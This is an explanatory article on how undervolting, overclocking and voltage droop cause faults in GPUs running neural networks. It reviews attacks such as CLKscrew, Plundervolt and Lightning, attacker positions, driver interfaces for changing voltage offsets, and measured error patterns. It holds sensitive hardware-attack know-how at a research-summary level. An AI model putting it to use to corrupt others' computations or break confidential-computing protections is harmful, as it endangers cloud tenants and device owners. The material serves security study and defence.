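# Voltage and Clock Fault Attacks on GPUs and Their Effect on Neural Networks

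## How a GPU's voltage and clock are controlled, and by whom

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that does the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once, and most large neural networks run on GPUs. Like any digital chip, a GPU computes correctly only while its supply voltage is high enough for the speed of its clock, the regular electrical pulse that paces its circuits. If the voltage is too low, signals inside the chip arrive late, and the chip may keep running while it stores wrong numbers. A voltage or clock fault attack causes such errors deliberately by lowering the voltage (undervolting), raising the clock speed (overclocking) or briefly disturbing the chip (a glitch). The attacker hopes the errors will affect a useful target, such as the output of an image classifier or an encryption routine that handles a secret key.

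Whether an attacker can induce faults in a given GPU depends a good deal on what controls its voltage and clock. On most machines, software controls both.

### What the GPU computes

A neural network is a chain of arithmetic steps called layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of learned weights W, adds a second list b and passes each result through a simple function f:

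y = f(Wx + b)

Nearly all the computation is in the product Wx. Each number in it is a sum of the form W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + …, often with thousands of terms. The last layer of a classifier produces one score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. For example, a network that recognizes handwritten digits produces ten scores, while a language model produces one for every word fragment in its vocabulary.

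The CPU, the machine's general-purpose processor, directs this work. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2021) attacked image classifiers on Nvidia cards through the power controls. Their paper, *Lightning*, describes the usual arrangement, in which the CPU loads the weights, feeds in the input and hands the heavy matrix operations to the GPU. Each handover starts a kernel, a program that the GPU runs across many threads at once, with each thread computing a small patch of the output. One classification can take dozens of kernels in a row, each using the results of the one before, so a wrong number early on can spread.

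How much damage a wrong number does depends partly on how the chip stores it. The common 32-bit floating-point format works like scientific notation in binary. One bit holds the sign, eight bits hold the exponent, which sets the scale, and 23 bits hold the mantissa, which gives the fine digits:

value = (−1)^sign × 1.mantissa × 2^(exponent − 127)

Flipping the last mantissa bit of the 32-bit number 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping its top exponent bit turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. Networks often run in 16-bit formats too, which have fewer mantissa bits and sometimes fewer exponent bits, but flipping the top exponent bit still changes the number far more than flipping the last mantissa bit.

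### Why the voltage changes while the chip runs

A chip could in principle run at one fixed voltage and one fixed clock speed. It would waste a lot of electricity. The power that a circuit spends on switching, its dynamic power, follows the relation

P ∝ C × V² × F

where V is the voltage, F the clock frequency and C the capacitance, roughly the amount of charge the circuit has to move at each switch. Cut voltage and frequency by 10% each and dynamic power falls by about 27%.

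A job that needs N clock cycles takes N/F seconds, so its dynamic energy is proportional to C × V² × F × N/F, and the frequency cancels. Slowing the clock therefore saves dynamic energy per job only if the voltage is also lowered, which a slower clock allows. This gives makers and operators a reason to run chips at the lowest voltage that still works. Makers add some extra voltage, called the guardband, above that minimum so that the chip still computes correctly when it is hot or old or when the load jumps.

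Dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS) makes these changes while the chip runs. It dates from 1994, according to Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo (2017), and almost every commodity device now has it. Their paper, *CLKscrew*, explains that makers gave software direct access to the regulators because good decisions about voltage and clock need quick information about how busy the machine is, and the operating system is the layer that has it. For a long time nobody examined closely whether that access was secure.

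### From the driver to the silicon

According to Qiu and colleagues, an Nvidia card draws power from the motherboard slot or from separate power connectors at a higher voltage than the chip can use. A voltage controller on the card lowers it, and the driver (the software through which the operating system runs the card) can change the controller's output. The clock signal starts at a low, steady frequency, from either a 100 MHz reference on the motherboard or a crystal on the card, usually of 27 MHz. A circuit called a phase-locked loop multiplies that frequency, or a divider lowers it, and the driver sets the ratio.

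AMD's path has one more stage, the power-management firmware on the GPU. AMD's *Performance levels and performance determinism* traces a request from the management tool to the kernel driver, then to this firmware, and finally to the clocks and power circuits. This matters for security because the firmware can reject a request that the driver has already passed on.

The manufacturer's table of voltage and frequency pairs, often drawn as a curve, lists a voltage that should be enough for each clock speed, guardband included. Enforcing these pairs in hardware would prevent much of the trouble, but Qiu and colleagues point out that hardware does not always do so. Where software can set the two values separately, an attacker can combine a high clock and a low voltage that are each within the permitted range but unsafe together. A check for out-of-range settings alone would miss this, so they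 consider it the stealthier way to attack.

### Where the idea came from

The attacks began on CPUs. Tang and colleagues worked on a Nexus 6 phone, whose Arm processor has a protected area called TrustZone that is supposed to keep code safe even when the phone's main operating system is hostile. All the CPU cores on this phone share one voltage supply, each core has its own clock, and a driver in the main operating system can set both. With only a malicious driver, the researchers pushed the processor past its limits while protected code was running. They extracted a secret key for AES, the standard cipher, and in a second attack they got TrustZone to load a program they had signed themselves. They stress that the root cause was the design of the power controls, which worked as intended but were designed without regard to whose computation was on the core, and not a hardware or software bug.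 The vendors reproduced the fault on an internal test device within three weeks.

VoltJockey (2019), by a group that included several of the later *Lightning* researchers, attacked TrustZone on an Arm phone by changing the voltage instead of the frequency. Two attacks published in 2020 targeted SGX, Intel's system of protected memory regions called enclaves. V0LTpwn corrupted computations inside enclaves by undervolting. *Plundervolt* used the privileged voltage interface to recover keys from cryptographic code, including code that used the processor's built-in AES instructions, and to create memory-safety errors in enclave programs that had no bugs. Intel responded by letting machines lock that interface. None of these attacks targeted a GPU, but software can also control a GPU's voltage, and *Lightning* applied the approach to GPUs almost unchanged.

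### Three kinds of attacker

The first kind of attacker controls privileged software, either the operating system or the hypervisor, which runs and separates the virtual machines on a shared server. This might be a dishonest cloud provider, a rogue administrator or an outsider who has broken in that far. On an ordinary server, they have little use for voltage faults because they can already read or alter the tenant's memory. Faults become useful under confidential computing, which uses hardware protection meant to keep a tenant's data and code safe from the server's operator. According to Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, the designers of SGX assume that the attacker controls the whole software stack, down to the hypervisor and the boot firmware. The threat model in *Lightning* is slightly narrower. Its hypervisor cannot read the tenant's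 memory or the GPU's memory, but it still runs the drivers that schedule work and manage power, and the attack uses this remaining control.

A person with physical access needs no permissions. They can disturb the power supply with their own equipment or fire electromagnetic pulses at the chip from close by. Wang and Oswald class such methods as non-invasive, unlike laser attacks, which require at least partly opening the chip's package. Non-invasive methods can still be difficult. Tang and colleagues list the usual obstacles, including soldering, finding the right pins, hardened epoxy and the risk of destroying the device, and say that the main advantage of attacking from software is avoiding them.

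An ordinary tenant has the least control. Tenants rent time on all or part of a GPU and can run kernels on it, but they have no administrator rights over the hardware. Anyone with a credit card can become a tenant in a public cloud, so a working attack from this position would matter more than one from either of the other two.

### What each can reach today

Nvidia's current interfaces let only administrators change most GPU settings. Nvidia's *Device Commands*, a reference for the company's management library, states that calls which change the state of a GPU need administrator rights and return an error to everyone else. On some older cards, however, ordinary users can by default turn automatic boosting on or off, and an administrator can give them access to certain other restricted calls until the driver next unloads. Locked clock speeds return to their defaults after a reboot or a driver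 reload, so an attacker who relies on them has to keep control of the machine.

The library's reference lists no call that sets the voltage directly, but *Lightning* reported that commands sent through Nvidia's management tool could bring the working voltage very low. The published interface may have changed since 2021, or the researchers may have used methods that the reference omits. In the forum thread *Documentation on voltage control in NVML*, a user looking for a voltage limit also found none, and said that a popular Windows overclocking program edits the curve easily.

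The library does offer an offset to the voltage and frequency curve. A positive offset assigns a faster clock to the same voltage, so the chip gets less voltage at any given clock. An administrator can therefore undervolt a card without setting a voltage directly. For Rubin and later architectures, NVIDIA has added an option to its command-line tool that accepts only negative offsets, which are safer because they give the chip more voltage than the clock needs. This limit applies only to that option. The library's older offset calls, which cover Maxwell and every architecture since, have no documented restriction on the sign.

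Consumer and datacentre cards differ in how much control they give, and the difference runs in opposite directions for the two makers. According to a reply in a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *How to force/lock SM and Memory clocks on RTX 5090 (Headless Linux)*, GeForce consumer cards give less control over clocks than datacentre cards do, and no clock setting can override the GPU's self-protection. A forum reply is weak evidence, and even if it is right, protecting a chip from damage does not guarantee that its calculations are correct.

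With AMD the consumer cards are the more open ones. Linux kernel documentation's *GPU Power/Thermal Controls and Monitoring* describes three generations of voltage control in AMD's driver. On older cards the user can set a clock and a voltage for each power level. A middle generation exposes three points on the curve. Several later ones accept a single voltage offset, which the chip adds to whatever the curve prescribes:

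target voltage = voltage from the curve + offset

The driver also reports a permitted range for these settings and accepts a replacement for the card's entire power table. The Linux kernel documentation for 2026 still lists this interface. AMD reports that the firmware on its MI300 and MI350 datacentre accelerators rejects the settings that force clocks to their minimum or maximum, which consumer RDNA 3 and RDNA 4 cards accept. The datacentre parts still accept the manual mode, which AMD requires for choosing clock ranges by hand.

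It is less clear how much control software has on embedded devices, such as phones and car computers. On AMD's combined CPU and GPU chips, the driver exposes clock limits but no voltage setting. NVIDIA's published interface for its automotive platform includes records of voltage and frequency points and requests to set clocks, but the records do not show that software can change those points. The Nexus 6 shows how much control a phone's kernel driver once had, at least over the CPU. Physical access is also a greater concern on embedded devices, because the owner of a phone or car can take it apart, while datacentre hardware is guarded and kept in locked cages.

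A tenant on a properly configured shared machine can reach none of these controls. In AMD's virtualised setups, the host keeps the management tools, and the operator partitions the GPU and caps its power through a separate library that AMD provides for the hypervisor side. A customer who rents a whole server may well be its administrator, but then there is no other tenant on the GPU to attack.

Several tenants can share one GPU. Wang and Oswald describe Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature, which splits a physical GPU into instances with their own compute cores, memory and cache. The instances are still on the same card and draw power through the same connectors. Each tenant decides what its own kernels do, and therefore how much current they draw and how abruptly. That current draw alone can lower the chip's voltage.

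## How low voltage or a fast clock makes a circuit compute wrongly

A low voltage or a fast clock can produce a wrong number when signals take longer to pass through the chip's circuits than the time between two clock ticks.

### One clock cycle

A GPU splits its arithmetic into short stages, with registers between them. A register is a row of one-bit storage cells called flip-flops. At each rising edge of the clock, a flip-flop copies whatever value is at its input and holds it until the next rising edge.

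Suppose a stage adds two numbers. At one clock edge, the registers in front of the adder release the numbers. The signals pass through a series of logic gates, each of which takes some picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to switch, and the sum appears at the input of the next register. That register stores it at the next edge. The sum has to arrive slightly before the edge and hold steady, and this short interval is the setup time. Tang and colleagues give the condition for a correct result, which in words is

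clock period ≥ flip-flop delay + longest path delay + setup time + K

where K is a constant that depends on the chip's design. The clock period is one divided by the clock frequency, so overclocking makes the left side smaller. Undervolting makes the path delay on the right side larger.

If the condition fails, which is called a timing violation, the flip-flop stores the value left over from the previous cycle. An ordinary flip-flop cannot detect this, so there is no error message. The violation does no harm if the old and new bits are the same. If a signal is still changing when the clock edge arrives, the flip-flop can settle on either value, which is one reason the same calculation at the same voltage can be right on one run and wrong on the next.

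### How much a lower voltage slows the circuit

Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, trained image classifiers on an undervolted Nvidia RTX 3090. They give the usual relation between the supply voltage V and the delay t of a logic gate:

t ∝ V / (V − Vth)^a

Vth is the threshold voltage, roughly the point at which a transistor starts to conduct, and the exponent a is usually between 1 and 2. A gate switches by moving charge. Lowering the supply voltage V reduces the amount of charge to move, but it reduces the current that moves it by a larger proportion, so the gate slows down. The closer V gets to Vth, the more each further reduction slows the gate.

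In one experiment, the researchers ran the card at 1,980 MHz, which gives a clock period of 505 picoseconds, and lowered the voltage from 1.031 V to 0.806 V. The following calculation assumes a threshold voltage of 0.35 V and an exponent of 1.3. The path delays, which include the flip-flop delay, the setup time and K, are also assumed.

delay at 0.806 V / delay at 1.031 V = (0.806 / 1.031) × (0.681 / 0.456)^1.3 ≈ 1.32

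Every path therefore takes about 32% longer. A path that took 380 picoseconds at the normal voltage now takes about 500 and still fits within the clock period, but one that took 390 now takes about 514 and misses the clock edge. Slowing the clock to 1,940 MHz would give the slower path enough time. At the normal voltage, that path would fail only if the clock went above about 2,560 MHz.

The estimated slowdown is sensitive to the assumed threshold voltage. It would be 26% with a threshold of 0.30 V and 39% with 0.40 V. The real card could still complete training at 0.806 V, so signals on nearly all of the paths it used must have arrived within the clock period.

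### Why the safe voltage varies

A slow path can cause an error only when a calculation uses it, and which paths a calculation uses depends partly on the numbers involved. In binary, adding 1 to 0110 changes only the last bit. Adding 1 to 0111 gives 1000, and in a simple adder the carry has to pass through three positions before the top bit is right, so this sum takes longer even though the instruction is the same. According to *GAVINA* (2025), which describes an undervolted neural network accelerator, high-order bits typically have large error rates because of these carry chains. The accelerator keeps the voltage up while it processes those bits and lowers it for the rest. Floating-point units in a GPU may behave differently, and nearly all the flipped bits that Omidi and colleagues found were in the mantissa.

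The voltage at which a GPU starts to fail also depends on the type of work it is doing. Mendes, Tomás and Roma (2022), in *Decoupling GPGPU voltage-frequency scaling for deep-learning applications*, wrote small kernels that each stressed one part of a GPU, and ran them at falling voltages on an AMD Vega 10 Frontier Edition and a Radeon 5700 XT. The arithmetic units and the level 2 cache, a store of recently used data on the chip, failed first. Branches in the kernels had no effect on the minimum voltage. On the Vega, whose memory has its own voltage setting, undervolting the memory at its default speeds caused no errors anywhere in the permitted range.

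Both cards also worked correctly at every permitted voltage when the clock was below 1,440 MHz on the Vega and 1,600 MHz on the Radeon. An attacker confined to the permitted range on these cards would therefore need to combine a low voltage with a high clock, which *Lightning* described as stealthy.

Two cards of the same model can also differ, because manufacturing is not perfectly uniform. *Safe Limits on Voltage Reduction Efficiency in GPUs* (Leng, Buyuktosunoglu and colleagues, 2015) compared five Nvidia GTX 780 cards and found that the minimum voltage for the same program differed by up to 0.07 V. Most of the difference was a fairly constant shift across all programs, so a setting that is barely safe on one card may produce errors on another. Cores within a single chip vary as well. *Core tunneling*, a proposal for reducing voltage margins, starts from the observation that some cores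 in a GPU are much more vulnerable than others.

Heat had a smaller effect in the tests by Leng and colleagues, where going from 40 °C to 70 °C raised the minimum voltage by about 0.02 V. Mendes and colleagues tested higher temperatures because their cards easily exceeded 70 °C in use. The safe voltage reduction stayed about the same up to 70–75 °C and then shrank. They attribute the decline to the lower mobility of charge carriers in a hot chip, which slows the transistors.

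There is less evidence on ageing. Leng and colleagues did not measure it, but they cite results from an IBM mainframe whose circuits slowed by only 1–2% in the long term. With the full guardband, that slowdown is probably negligible, but in the worked example a 1% slowdown would be just enough to make the 380-picosecond path fail at 0.806 V.

### Why sudden demand lowers the voltage

The voltage that a regulator supplies is higher than the voltage that the transistors receive. The wiring in between has resistance R and inductance L, and with a current I flowing through it the chip gets

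actual voltage = supply voltage − I × R − L × (rate of change of I)

The I × R term depends on how much current the chip draws. The last term depends on how quickly the current rises, and it can be large for a moment even when the average power is modest. Engineers call the resulting dip in voltage a voltage droop. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that a GPU's current can change by 2,000 amperes per microsecond or more when it goes from idle to full load. Across an assumed inductance of 10 picohenries, that rate alone lowers the voltage by 0.02 V. The same paper gives the usual tolerance as 5–10% around the nominal voltage.

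Leng and colleagues found indirect evidence that droop matters more than heat or differences between cards. They ran 57 programs on a GTX 680 at a fixed clock and temperature. The lowest voltage at which each program ran correctly ranged from 0.89 V to 0.99 V. They did not measure voltage noise, but because the card and temperature were the same, they concluded that the programs must be causing different amounts of it.

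They then looked for its source. Resistance was not the main cause, since the programs that drew the most power would then have needed the most voltage, and they did not. Copying data between CPU and GPU was not the cause either, since it worked at 0.89 V. Starting the threads gradually made no difference. The remaining explanation was activity inside the running kernels. Cores probably stall while they wait for data, then all resume at once, which makes the current surge.

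A voltage droop can affect only part of a chip. Leng, Zu and Reddi, in *GPU Voltage Noise*, simulated an older card, the GTX 480, and found two dominant patterns. Fast droops, at around 100 MHz, affected only a small cluster of neighbouring cores and followed bursts of activity after a stall in those cores. Slower droops, at around 1 MHz, affected every core and occurred when cores across the chip missed the cache or started new work at the same time. A local droop could therefore cause a timing violation in a few cores while the others compute correctly.

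Repetition can make a droop much worse. The power network contains inductance L and capacitance C, and like a pendulum it has a natural frequency:

f = 1 / (2π√(LC))

If the chip's power use rises and falls near the resonant frequency, each swing adds to the last. Jiang, Garrigus and colleagues (2026) simulated this for an Nvidia A100, a datacentre GPU, in *Exploration of LLM Workload Reliability based on di/dt Effects and Voltage Droops*. A 100-watt swing far from resonance caused voltage droops of 45–80 mV. At resonance, in the tens of megahertz, a swing of only 10 watts caused a droop of more than 105 mV within four cycles.

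In the simulations, matrix multiplications from two ordinary language models, Gemma3 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, caused droops of 45–120 mV on a nominal 1 V supply, which is close to this range. These numbers are estimates because the researchers scaled their model of the A100's power network up from one for a Pentium 4. They also show measurements from an industry GPU laboratory in which modern workloads lowered the voltage of an unidentified chip by up to 28%.

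At a card's normal settings, the guardband is meant to absorb such dips, but undervolting uses it up. Under the same assumptions, a 0.1 V droop from 1.031 V would slow the 380-picosecond path to about 420 picoseconds, which is harmless. The same droop from 0.806 V would slow it to about 605 picoseconds, well past the clock edge. An attacker can also design a workload to cause droop.

Jiang and colleagues estimate that a 10% voltage guardband increases power use by about 20%, as expected when power rises with the square of the voltage. *Experimental Verification of Fast Voltage Droop Correction Circuits* (2026) tests an alternative to a wide guardband, which is to slow the clock briefly when a droop begins, though it is difficult to detect the droop quickly enough.

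### Correct, silently wrong, crashed

As the voltage falls, a GPU typically produces only correct results at first, then produces some wrong ones while still responding normally, and finally crashes. Wrong results in the second stage are called silent data corruption.

An attacker who wants wrong answers needs a voltage that causes errors without crashing the GPU, and not every part of the chip has one. In tests by Mendes and colleagues, the arithmetic units produced errors over a range of voltages before the GPU crashed, but the level 2 cache either worked correctly or crashed the GPU. A kernel that uses the cache heavily may therefore crash before it produces any useful error.

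The effect of a late bit also depends on the program. A late bit in data gives a wrong number, but one in a memory address or loop condition can make the program access the wrong memory or run a loop the wrong number of times. Leng and colleagues found that 37 of their 57 programs mainly returned wrong results below the safe voltage, while the other 20 mainly crashed. The crash-prone programs had more branches and function calls inside their loops. Matrix multiplication, which is the main work of a neural network, has few of these and a fixed number of steps, which suggests that it would mainly return wrong results rather than crash.

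*VeSGA* (2026) reports the same division on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. As the clock speed was raised and the voltage lowered, the part that handled data got worse gradually, but the part that controlled the sequence of operations did not. At the normal clock speed, every result stayed exact as the voltage was lowered from its normal 0.85 V to 0.65 V, the regulator's minimum.

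The regions overlap because the outcome of any one run is partly chance. Leng and colleagues ran one program 100 times at 11.3% below the normal voltage. It finished correctly 63 times, gave a silently wrong result 36 times and stopped with an error once. The middle region is also narrow. For another program, the share of failed runs jumped from 3% to 90% as the reduction went from 10% to 12%. The researchers suggest that chip designers tend to leave many paths only just fast enough, so once one path fails, a slightly lower voltage makes many others fail too. The operating system usually crashed once the voltage was 4–5% below the program's safe limit, a gap of about 50 mV on the GTX 680.

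Omidi and colleagues describe the approach to the limit with a simple formula:

probability of a fault ≈ e^(−β(V − Vmin))

Vmin is the minimum stable voltage, and β measures how sensitive the hardware is. Under this formula, each equal drop in voltage multiplies the risk of an error by the same factor. The formula is approximate, but it fits the general pattern in which errors are very rare at first and then suddenly common.

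Raising the clock has the same effect as lowering the voltage. In *Improving Energy Saving of One-sided Matrix Decompositions on CPU-GPU Heterogeneous Systems* (2023), researchers reduced a GPU's guardband on Linux with the clock offset in Nvidia's management library. The GPU made no errors at 1,800 MHz. At higher speeds it made silent errors, which became more frequent as the clock rose, and the researchers attributed them to too little core voltage for the clock. The experiment confirms that the offset is enough to move a card from error-free operation to silent errors.

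### How wide the guardband is

The measured guardbands are large. In the table, the ranges for the four GTX cards reflect differences between programs.

| GPU | Reduction below normal voltage before failure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GTX 480 | 11.5–23.3% | Leng and colleagues |
| Nvidia GTX 580 | 11.6–20.3% | Leng and colleagues |
| Nvidia GTX 680 | 9.2–18.3% | Leng and colleagues |
| Nvidia GTX 780 | 14–22.5% | Leng and colleagues |
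| AMD Vega 10, at 1,600 MHz | about 17% | Mendes and colleagues |
| Nvidia RTX 3090 | 19–22%, with some bit errors | Omidi and colleagues |

The figure for the Vega comes from the cache and arithmetic tests. The paper's summary gives a higher figure, over 20% for both AMD cards. *Predictive Guardbanding* (Leng, Buyuktosunoglu and colleagues, 2019), a later version of the Nvidia study, added the image classifier AlexNet to the test programs and reported the same ranges.

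These percentages also depend on what counts as a failure. For programs that use floating-point numbers, Leng and colleagues counted any output within 0.01% of the reference as correct. The RTX 3090 figure uses an even looser criterion, the lowest voltage at which training reliably finished. When the researchers repeated a matrix multiplication a billion times at the lowest stable setting, they found flipped bits.

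People first measured these margins to save energy. In an early study of neural networks, *Exploiting non-conventional DVFS on GPUs*, Mendes, Tomás and Roma trained four image classifiers on the Vega 10 at up to 150 mV below the normal voltage. Training used up to 38% less energy, and the accuracy of all four classifiers stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the normal result, with no consistent rise or fall.

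The settings that saved 38% also slowed the clock. At the highest clock speed, undervolting saved 20–24%. Controlling voltage separately saved no more energy than choosing a slower voltage and clock pair from AMD's table, but it shortened training by up to 10%. For LeNet, one of the four networks, the best setting was the one AMD's voltages already gave.

On the RTX 3090, Omidi and colleagues kept the clock at 1,980 MHz throughout and reported 34–39% less power. The figures almost exactly match what you would get if power scaled with the square of the voltage, so they may have been calculated rather than measured. All three of their networks still trained to full accuracy on ordinary images.

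## What the errors look like on real GPUs

Researchers who have examined the wrong values that GPUs produce have mostly found errors that differ from a single random bit flip, though they disagree about what the errors look like. Studies of faulty neural networks often model a hardware error as a single random flip.

In 2021, two researchers at Tel Aviv University overclocked an Nvidia card and studied the incorrect bytes in its output. Omidi and colleagues compared the results of an RTX 3090, bit by bit, at its normal voltage and at its lowest stable voltage. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a gate-level model of a datacentre GPU. They fixed one signal at a time permanently at 0 or 1 and ran 63 small test programs, which took more than three million simulator hours. In *Hard Data on Soft Errors*, Haque and Pande (2009) raised the memory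 clock of a consumer card to check that their memory tester worked.

| Source | Chip | Method | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tel Aviv researchers, 2021 | Nvidia card | Overclocking | Mostly whole bytes with all eight bits inverted |
| Omidi and colleagues | Nvidia RTX 3090 | Undervolting to the lowest stable voltage | Nearly all in the mantissa |
| Tung and colleagues | Simulated datacentre GPU | Permanent faults in the logic | Half of the wrong values zeroed, most of the rest with several flipped bits |
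| Haque and Pande | Nvidia GeForce 9500 GT | Faster memory clock | Visible only with some data patterns |

### How many bits change at once

Errors on the overclocked card in Tel Aviv affected whole bytes, and single-bit flips were rare. The vast majority of faulty bytes had all eight bits inverted, so 00010110, for example, would become 11101001.

Single-bit flips were a minority in the simulation too. Tung and colleagues counted the flipped bits in each corrupted value, excluding values that had turned into zeros or special codes. At most 40% of the remaining values had a single flipped bit, whichever part of the chip contained the fault. For comparison, they cite a study of Alibaba's CPU clusters in which 72–98% of flips were single.

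One bad signal can easily change several bits of a result, and the number of flipped bits is a poor guide to the size of the error. For example, if the carry out of the lowest position is lost in the sum 0111 + 1, the adder produces 0110 (6) instead of 1000 (8). Three of the four bits are wrong, but the result is off by only two.

### Data left over from an earlier read

The Tel Aviv researchers found strong evidence that the errors they saw came from reads that returned leftover data. The errors lined up with 32-byte blocks, each the size of one memory transaction on the card and large enough to hold eight 32-bit numbers. The mechanism resembles a single flip-flop keeping its old value when a new one arrives late.

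This alignment suggests that the fault occurs on the path between the memory and the cores, but it does not show which clock was too fast. The memory and the cores have separate clocks, and overclocking either could disrupt a transfer, though a fast memory clock would be the more direct cause.

The 2009 experiment fits the leftover-data explanation, and its errors certainly came from the memory clock, which Haque and Pande raised in steps to about a third above normal. Tests that filled the memory with one repeated value found no errors at any speed. The most sensitive test wrote a pattern at every twentieth position and its inverse everywhere else, and it found errors at lower speeds than the other tests.

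Leftover reads would produce this result, because old data from another location looks right when every location holds the same value but wrong when the other locations hold the inverse. Haque and Pande instead suggest that a spacing of 20 is unlikely to match the layout of the memory chips, so the tested positions are more exposed to interference from neighbouring cells.

Leftover data alone does not explain why the Tel Aviv bytes were inverted, because a random leftover byte is the exact inverse of the correct one only once in 256 times. Perhaps the test data mixed a pattern with its inverse, in which case errors in the weights of a real network would be less regular. The memory link may also have inverted the bytes. Many kinds of graphics memory save power by sending some bytes inverted, with one extra bit to mark them, and a leftover marker would make the receiver invert a correct byte.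 Both explanations are conjecture, and an attacker could expect inverted bytes in any data only if the second is right.

Old memory contents also appear to explain the zeros in the simulation. Tung and colleagues found that 50.68% of the corrupted values were zero in every bit, even though they had fixed signals at 0 and at 1 about equally often. They attribute this to faults in the control circuits, which can stop a calculation or disturb the address for its result, so that the output memory keeps its initial zeros. In a real program that reuses its memory, the same fault would probably leave previous results there, which would look like ordinary numbers.

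### Errors in the fine digits

The undervolted RTX 3090 produced much milder errors. Omidi and colleagues repeated a multiplication a billion times, a test they adapted from earlier CPU work, and nearly all the bit flips were in the mantissa.

The researchers also ran a trained network at both voltages and found its accuracy nearly identical. Earlier work on other kinds of chips had reported that undervolting reduced accuracy. They conclude that the individual errors on their card were too small to change a prediction in one pass through the network.

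In the simulation, too, higher bits were less likely to flip, and exponent bits flipped least often. Tung and colleagues attribute this to the logic that computes an exponent, which is simpler than the logic that computes a mantissa.

The most conspicuous errors, infinity and NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as zero divided by zero), are rare. The floating-point format reserves an exponent of all ones for them, and an ordinary value usually needs several exponent flips to reach it. Together they made up 1.01% of the corrupted values in the simulation, so a program that checked only for them would have missed almost all of the corrupted values.

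### Training on a card that makes errors

Omidi and colleagues wanted to know whether the small errors from training an image classifier on an undervolted card would make it harder to fool with adversarial inputs. These are images with small changes calculated to make the classifier answer wrongly.

The researchers trained three networks (LeNet, VGG-6 and MobileNetV3) on two standard datasets, MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small colour photographs. They also trained a second copy of each network at the reduced voltage, using the same random seed and starting weights. Afterwards they ran every network at normal voltage and attacked it with projected gradient descent, which adjusts the pixels step by step to increase the network's error while keeping the total change within a set limit. This attack assumes the attacker knows all of the network's weights.

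The networks from the undervolted card classified more of the altered images correctly at every limit where either twin still got any right, and the gap widened as the attacks became stronger. They also did better when both twins had undergone adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data. No faults occurred during these attacks, so any extra robustness must have been in the weights. That is an advantage over defences that add random noise during inference, because an attacker can average such noise away.

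It is doubtful how far this gain extends to larger networks. All three networks tested are small, and the gain was noticeably smaller for MobileNetV3 than for the two shallower ones. The researchers think deeper networks absorb small errors before they reach the output. If so, the effect would probably be weaker in large models. They call their results preliminary and plan to test larger networks.

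The cause is also uncertain. According to the paper, errors enter every arithmetic operation and act as mild noise, which other research has found to improve robustness. But the researchers needed a billion multiplications to make the errors measurable. If errors are that rare, many training steps may have contained few or none. Some of the gap could also be chance, because GPU training can produce slightly different networks from the same seed. Parallel threads may add numbers in a different order each time, which can change the rounding. Repeated runs, and a comparison with artificial noise of the same size at normal voltage, would help show whether the faults are responsible.

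Mild undervolting would have been useless for sabotaging these networks, since their accuracy on ordinary images did not suffer.

### Why the findings differ

The most convincing explanation is that the experiments disturbed different parts of the card. The 32-byte blocks in the Tel Aviv results suggest that the memory path was disturbed. Omidi and colleagues lowered the core voltage, which slows the arithmetic units and caches on the GPU chip. The separate memory chips normally have their own power supply.

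The positions of the flipped bits support this. In a 32-bit floating-point number, two of the four bytes contain at least one exponent bit. If the RTX 3090 had been inverting whole bytes at random, about half of its errors would have changed the exponent, but hardly any did.

Haque and Pande designed a test that could separate memory errors from arithmetic errors on a single card. It uses a number generator that starts at zero and returns to zero after a known number of steps. The program runs the generator for either one full cycle or four, and each time writes the same amount of output, which should be all zeros. Memory errors should be equally common in both runs, but arithmetic errors should be more common in the longer one, which does four times as much calculation. The test could be run on the same card first with the memory clock raised and then with the core voltage lowered, to see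 which kind of error each change produces.

How close the card runs to failure probably matters as well. Omidi and colleagues stopped at the lowest stable voltage, whereas the Tel Aviv researchers went far enough that their card sometimes crashed. They also found that heat contributed to the error rate, though not as the only cause. An attacker has no reason to stop where the RTX 3090 experiment did. At a lower voltage, more signals arrive late, and the errors may well reach the exponent before the card crashes. None of these studies compared both conditions on the same card, so it is hard to say how much of the difference this explains.

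Some GPUs produce memory errors even when no one is attacking them. Haque and Pande tested more than 20,000 Nvidia GPUs whose owners were donating computing time to Folding@home. Two-thirds showed memory errors that depended on the data pattern, and overclocking did not explain all of them. Nine cards in well-controlled conditions showed none. These are old cards without error-correcting memory. The newer of the two generations surveyed had almost ten times fewer errors, but a wrong value from a consumer card is still weak evidence of an attack.

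The simulation used a different kind of fault from both experiments. Tung and colleagues simulated permanent defects, such as those caused by wear, one at a time and spread evenly over the chip's logic. A low voltage causes temporary errors, mainly on the slowest paths and possibly many at once. Tung and colleagues argue that a fault's origin matters little, because most local faults, including delays, travel to the output through the same circuits and leave similar patterns.

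That is plausible for the shape of an error, such as several wrong bits in one number, but less plausible for the percentages. The simulation produced about 600 million corrupted values from 25,000 cases of silent corruption, an average of 24,000 per case. A permanent fault in a control circuit can corrupt much of a program's output, and because the percentages count values, each such fault affects them heavily. A late signal in one clock cycle would usually corrupt fewer values, so zeroed values are probably not half of all errors in a voltage attack.

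All of these chips are from Nvidia, and there is less evidence for AMD. *Electrical-Level Attacks on CPUs, FPGAs, and GPUs* (Mahmoud, Lenders and Stojilović, 2022) describes an attack that caused random faults in an AMD Polaris card through its voltage and frequency controls, but does not break the faults down by bit.

### Corrupted instructions and crashes

A GPU fetches both instructions and data from memory, so a fault on the memory path can change either one. As the error rate rose in the Tel Aviv experiment, the card occasionally stopped responding, crashed or became extremely slow. Some kernels ended with an illegal instruction error, and others with an error about an invalid program counter, the register that holds the address of the next instruction.

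The researchers took these messages as a sign that overclocking corrupts instructions. The first message is good evidence of this, but a damaged jump address could have caused the second even if every instruction was intact. They also speculated that an attacker might hide a malicious instruction in harmless-looking code and rely on a predictable fault to reveal it. They did not demonstrate this, and it would require faults far more precise than any they reported.

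Corrupted instructions mostly hinder an attacker who only wants wrong answers, because the resulting crashes may alert the operator. In the simulation, 28,000 cases ended in a hang or a detected error, and 25,000 ended in silent corruption.

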